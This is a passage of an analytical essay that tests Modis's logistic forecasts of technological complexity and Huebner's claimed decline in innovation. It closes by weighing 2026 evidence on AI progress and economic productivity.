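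That result is still within the usual scatter of the milestones, so it doesn't rule out a logistic curve, but it does suggest a later and higher peak. The equally weighted logistic fit to the 2002 data, which had its midpoint in the late 2010s, gives about 27 years for this interval. That is almost exactly right, but the fit left the midpoint so uncertain that the match must be partly luck.

Adding artificial intelligence as a milestone also changes which curve scores better. With equal weights and only the 27 original intervals, the exponential scored slightly better than the logistic on the Akaike and Bayesian criteria. When the new interval is added and both curves are refitted, the logistic leads by small margins, 2.6 on the Akaike criterion and 1.3 on the Bayesian.

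The list of 14 gives a clearer result. Modis judges his fit to it by R², but the internet's value accounts for about half of the variation that this R² measures, and that value depends entirely on the date given to artificial intelligence. A fairer comparison fits both curves, with equal weights, to the logarithms of the 13 intervals between the dates in the 2026 paper. The sum of squared errors is then 2.7 for the exponential and 1.1 for the logistic, which scores better by about 9 on both criteria. The logistic still scores better by nearly 6 on the Akaike criterion if gene editing and deep learning count as a separate milestone in 2012.

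This is better evidence for a bend than anything in Modis's papers. The intervals on his newer list are no longer shrinking as fast as they did before the twentieth century. But the calculation relies on the list being sound, and a compiler who was hesitant to include recent events would produce the same bend.

#### The moving peak

The midpoint of the new fit to the major events is at milestone number 13.71, which corresponds to about 2015, compared with 1990 for the 2002 fit. Adding one milestone and revising the list therefore moved the peak by about 25 years, or less than one milestone number.

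The new date is no more certain than the old one. The equally weighted fit to the same 13 intervals puts the peak around 1980, and adding a milestone in 2012 moves it to about 2012. It is therefore much easier to detect a bend in the data than to date a peak. If the bend is real, change may have stopped accelerating at its old rate without starting to slow down.

The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about the fit to all 128 events. Its published midpoint is 13.75, which corresponds to 2016. The published parameters give about 2049, 2082 and 2135 for the next three milestones, but Modis prints 2052, 2092 and 2163. His dates would follow from a midpoint of about 13.25, which corresponds to 2002. The 2023 preprint already had the date of 2052, so the printed forecasts may be left over from an earlier fit. The parameters and dates for the major events agree, and the 2026 paper uses only those.

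Only one of the two forecasts supports Modis's statement that artificial intelligence will add more complexity than the internet. The forecast from major events gives artificial intelligence a complexity change of 0.0363, which is 2 percent above the internet's 0.0357. The forecast from all events gives it 0.0350, slightly below the internet's value.

### The comparison with population growth

In the 2025 and 2026 papers, Modis looks for support outside the milestones. He fits a logistic curve to world population since 1950 and finds that the yearly increase peaks in 1997. He plots this increase beside the complexity curve and reports that population growth leads by 23 to 25 years. He points out that a newborn needs about that long to grow up and start contributing to society. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a declining population means declining innovation, and Modis extends this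 to say that slower population growth means less innovation 25 years later.

He accepts that the match doesn't prove a cause. It is weak even as a coincidence, because population growth's 25-year lead over complexity depends on a forecast. His chart shows complexity peaking with artificial intelligence in 2023, but that value can't be measured until the next milestone arrives. The highest measured value is for the internet in 1995, two years before population growth peaked. Using the fitted midpoint of about 2015 reduces population growth's lead to 18 years, and using the original midpoint of 1990 would have put complexity seven years ahead.

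The choice of population measure also matters. According to Our World in Data, percentage growth peaked in 1963, at 2.3 percent a year. Adding 25 years gives 1988, which would have matched Modis's 2002 result closely. With two measures of growth and several possible peaks in complexity, at least one pair of dates was likely to be about a generation apart.

His population curve may also level off too early. It reaches 9 billion in 2040, close to its ceiling, while the United Nations (2024) put world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. As long as the population grows, even slowly, there are more potential inventors each year, so Hanson's argument about a shrinking population doesn't imply that innovation should already have begun to decline.

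Modis also draws a parallel with the baby boomers. He dates their lives from 1934 to 2052 and says this period straddles the peak of complexity. But a span of 118 years would include almost any peak near the present.

### What could count against the forecast before 2050

Events have not yet contradicted the newer forecast, but only three years have passed since the date of its last milestone. Modis expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052 and suggests it could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

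An exponential fitted to the same 13 intervals puts the next milestone about five and a half years after artificial intelligence, in 2028 or 2029, and the end of the series around 2033. The equally weighted logistic puts the next milestone in the 2060s. A new milestone before about 2035 would be closer to the exponential's forecast than to Modis's, and one before 2030 would count strongly against his. If none has occurred by the late 2030s, the exponential will have failed again, by a wider margin than before.

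The futurist John Smart argues that transitions to new kinds of networks raise speed and complexity by orders of magnitude. If artificial intelligence is the start of such a transition, the next milestone should come after a much shorter interval than the last one did.

Modis's method makes an early milestone hard to recognise, though. He merges events that are close together, and his cluster around 1950 spans the 18 years from the Second World War to Sputnik. By that precedent, he could assign anything artificial intelligence brings about before the mid-2030s to the milestone he already has. Merging later events would also make that milestone's date later and lengthen the interval since the internet, so rapid progress in the next decade would look like a slowdown.

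To avoid this, someone would have to decide now which events would count as separate milestones and how to date them, preferably with judges other than Modis. Examples might be a machine that designs its own successors without human help and a treatment that substantially slows human ageing.

Even a fair test could not confirm the predicted decline before 2051. Modis's measure of complexity change falls only when the interval between milestones is longer than the one before, and the last interval, which ended with artificial intelligence, was 28 years.

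## Other measures of whether change has slowed

Modis's forecasts depend on a few very large events, so his list allows only a few comparisons per century. Researchers who count thousands of smaller events can compare one decade with the next. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California, made the best-known count of this kind. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873 and was declining rapidly. Huebner's peak is 117 years earlier than Modis's, which is in 1990.

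### Events per billion people

Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It lists 8,583 important events, and he used the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of events per year divided by world population. Averaged over decades, the rate was highest around 1845 and fell throughout the twentieth century. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), an article in *New Scientist*, reports that by the early 2000s it was about seven events per year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

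He then fitted a modified bell curve to the yearly figures from 1453 to 2003:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × e^(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. If population stayed constant, the curve would peak in 1832. Population growth makes it taller and narrower, which moves the peak to 1873. The exact year means little, because the curve varies by only about 1 percent between 1850 and 1900.

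Huebner thought an economic limit was the most likely cause of the decline. Beyond that limit, new technologies might be physically possible but not worth their cost. To estimate it, he multiplied the curve by population and added up all the past and future events this implied. By this estimate, the world had reached 85 percent of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. If some 7,200 events make up 85 percent of the total, about 1,300 important developments remain.

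He also projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He told *New Scientist* that he was not predicting a return to the Dark Ages, however. A much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total.

As a second measure, Huebner divided the number of patents issued each year to US residents by the US population. This avoided a problem with the worldwide figures: much of the world's population growth took place in poor countries that contributed little to new technology. Patents per head peaked in 1916 and then declined overall, though they rose noticeably in the 1990s.

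Huebner's estimate of the limit, like Modis's ceiling, depends on assuming a bell-shaped curve. But Huebner's data include more than a century of decline after the peak, while the highest value on Modis's lists has always been the last one measured.

### What dividing by population does

By Huebner's own figures, events per head can fall even if technology has no limit, whereas he expected them to grow exponentially in that case. The exponential he fitted for comparison to the level of technology before 1873 grows by 0.7 percent a year, doubling about once a century. World population rose from 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion during the twentieth century, so on this exponential events per head fall by almost half over that century.

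On the exponential, events per head rise as long as population grows by less than 0.7 percent a year. On the estimates Huebner used, population grew by about 0.4 percent a year from 1850 to 1875 and 0.8 percent from 1875 to 1900, so the peak would come around 1875, close to the date he found. Faster population growth can therefore explain the date of his peak without any limit to technology. It does not explain the whole decline, because events per head fall by about half between 1873 and 2004 on the exponential and by two thirds on his fitted curve.

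Multiplying Huebner's curve by world population gives the number of events per year worldwide. He did not print these totals.

| Year | Events per year per billion people | Events per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 2.9 | 23 |

The worldwide total peaks around 1980, more than a century after the rate per head and only ten years before Modis's peak in 1990. The two dates may be close by chance, since any bell curve must eventually fall and a book published in 2004 may have omitted important events from the preceding decades.

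The same division has the opposite effect on Modis's milestones. The next table shows their frequency divided by the average world population during each interval, with artificial intelligence in 2023 as the latest milestone.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Milestones per century | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 316 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
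| Modern physics, radio, car | 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Internet | 28 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Modis's own milestones peak in the first half of the twentieth century when counted per person. Most of the gap between Huebner's peak in 1873 and Modis's in 1990 therefore comes from Huebner's decision to divide by population. Huebner also gave a minor improvement the same weight as the transistor, while Modis kept only a few large clusters of milestones and measured the years between them.

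Events per head are a reasonable measure of how productive the average person is as an inventor, but a poor measure of how fast the world is changing, because any number of people can use the same invention. For example, *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) reports that income per person rose about sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan between 1950 and 2000, though neither country produced many innovations per head. Life in both countries changed enormously, largely through technologies invented elsewhere.

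### The replies of 2005

Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's events were an arbitrary list with "no basis as a measure of innovation". The criticism is fair, though a little inconsistent, because Kurzweil was about to publish fifteen lists of historical events as evidence of acceleration. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the key ideas behind nanotechnology, suggested tracking specific capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He acknowledged that only some of these had grown exponentially. He also expected nanotechnology to take progress well above Huebner's curve, but only after many years of research.

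John Smart, who reviewed the paper for the same journal, accepted the finding with a reservation. He argued that innovation was becoming harder to see as computers did more of it. For example, a modern car's design and supply chain involve a huge amount of computation that nobody records as inventions. He also suggested that people lose interest in new technology once it has met their basic needs, in which case a decline would reflect weaker demand rather than a limit on what is possible.

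Huebner replied that it made no difference whether people or machines did the innovating, and that anything the chroniclers of technology did not notice was probably minor. This is a weak answer, because Smart was questioning whether chroniclers notice everything important. But Smart's argument also has a problem, because nobody can show that the pace is rising by citing innovations that leave no record.

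The pattern in Huebner's figures does not appear only in Bunch and Hellemans, the reference book he used. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, the psychologist Michael Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But the compilers of both books could share the same habits of selection, and a correlation is weak evidence for the year of a peak.

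Buera and colleagues reached a different result with a much longer list. They used language models to search English Wikipedia for technological innovations and found 54,079 up to 1999. In their data, innovations per head have risen in the United States for more than two centuries, with no peak around 1916. The rate stagnated in Britain after the first industrial revolution and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. The researchers stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover later innovations, whereas Huebner counted events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004. Forgotten nineteenth-century inventions could still be missing from the Wikipedia list, because its editors also look back from the present.

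### How Huebner's forecast has fared

The original list ends in 2003, so it cannot show directly whether the rate fell below three in 2024. The forecast amounts to about 23 important events worldwide that year. Bunch and Hellemans used a generous standard of importance, listing 37 space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003 as separate entries. A list with the same standard would probably include more than 23 events for 2024, but nobody can be sure without compiling it. Huebner cited the shuttle entries as a reason to think the true decline was steeper than his graph showed.

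Later patent figures clearly count against his argument. Smart found that patents per head had already returned to 95 percent of their 1914 peak, according to a passage from Smart's review quoted in stbalbach's MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). The think tank Brookings reported in *Patenting Prosperity* that by 2013 American inventors were patenting at their highest rate since the industrial revolution.

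This does not prove that Americans became more inventive, because changes in patent law also affect the numbers. But the same objection applies to the decline after 1916, which Huebner used as evidence for a limit. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues built patent-based indices of technology for 1840 to 2010, which show several waves of innovation instead of a single rise and fall.

Huebner also suggested that the decline might have occurred because people were reaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, he wrote, future inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate of innovation again. Rapid progress in AI would therefore be evidence against his economic limit but compatible with a limit set by the brain.

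### Research that gets harder

More recent work has looked for a slowdown in the content of research. UNIDO's *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* summarises a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, because it seems to have made that work unnecessary, and as consolidating existing knowledge if they cite both. Scores run from −1 for the most consolidating to 1 for the most disruptive. The average for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

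The main criticism concerns papers that the database lists without references. Such a paper automatically gets the maximum score of 1, because later papers can't be counted as citing its references. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues showed that most of these papers do have references that the database failed to record. Missing references were more common for older papers, and Holst's team attributed the reported decline to this error. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still fell significantly when they left those papers out. The decline may therefore be real but much smaller than originally reported.

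Even a real decline would not show that technology is changing more slowly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same pace because companies hired more researchers. Change would start to slow once the number of researchers, or of machines that help them, stopped growing fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty.

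### AI progress and productivity in 2026

The pace of artificial intelligence, the latest milestone on Modis's new list, can be measured directly in several ways. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

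The evaluation organisation METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, with eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

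This is good evidence that AI had not passed its period of fastest growth by late 2025. The size of the acceleration is less clear, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Many of the tasks also have clear right answers, unlike much ordinary work. Progress within AI is also uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record on mathematics tests but trailed an Anthropic model on software engineering.

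Economic statistics show much less so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026), a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model to estimate the effect of the boom in data centre construction. He found that it had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Adding the effect of higher share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6 percent. These figures cover extra spending and exclude any gains in productivity. Furman sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity too, but calls them "debatable and not large".

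Furman was more specific in July, when the Chinese business outlet Yicai interviewed him for Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026). American output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, roughly 14 percent in total, and he thought AI might account for about half a percentage point of that. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are more cautious still, concluding in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

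Companies take time to learn how to use a new technology, so low productivity growth is not evidence that change peaked around 1990. Furman estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not really adopted it, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it.

Fast progress in AI does not rule out a general slowdown either. If AI makes up 5 percent of all technological change and its pace doubles, the total rises by only 5 percent, and a slowdown of slightly more than 5 percent in everything else would cancel that out. If AI makes up half, the same doubling raises the total by 50 percent. Nobody knows AI's actual share, for the same reason that nobody can say how important the transistor was compared with the steam engine.

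AI could have a larger effect by speeding up research in other fields. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now say they use language models almost as much as specialised AI tools, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a growing role for AI in mathematics papers. AI must be widely used to speed up discovery across the sciences, but measuring any acceleration would require comparing each field's results before and after researchers adopted the models.
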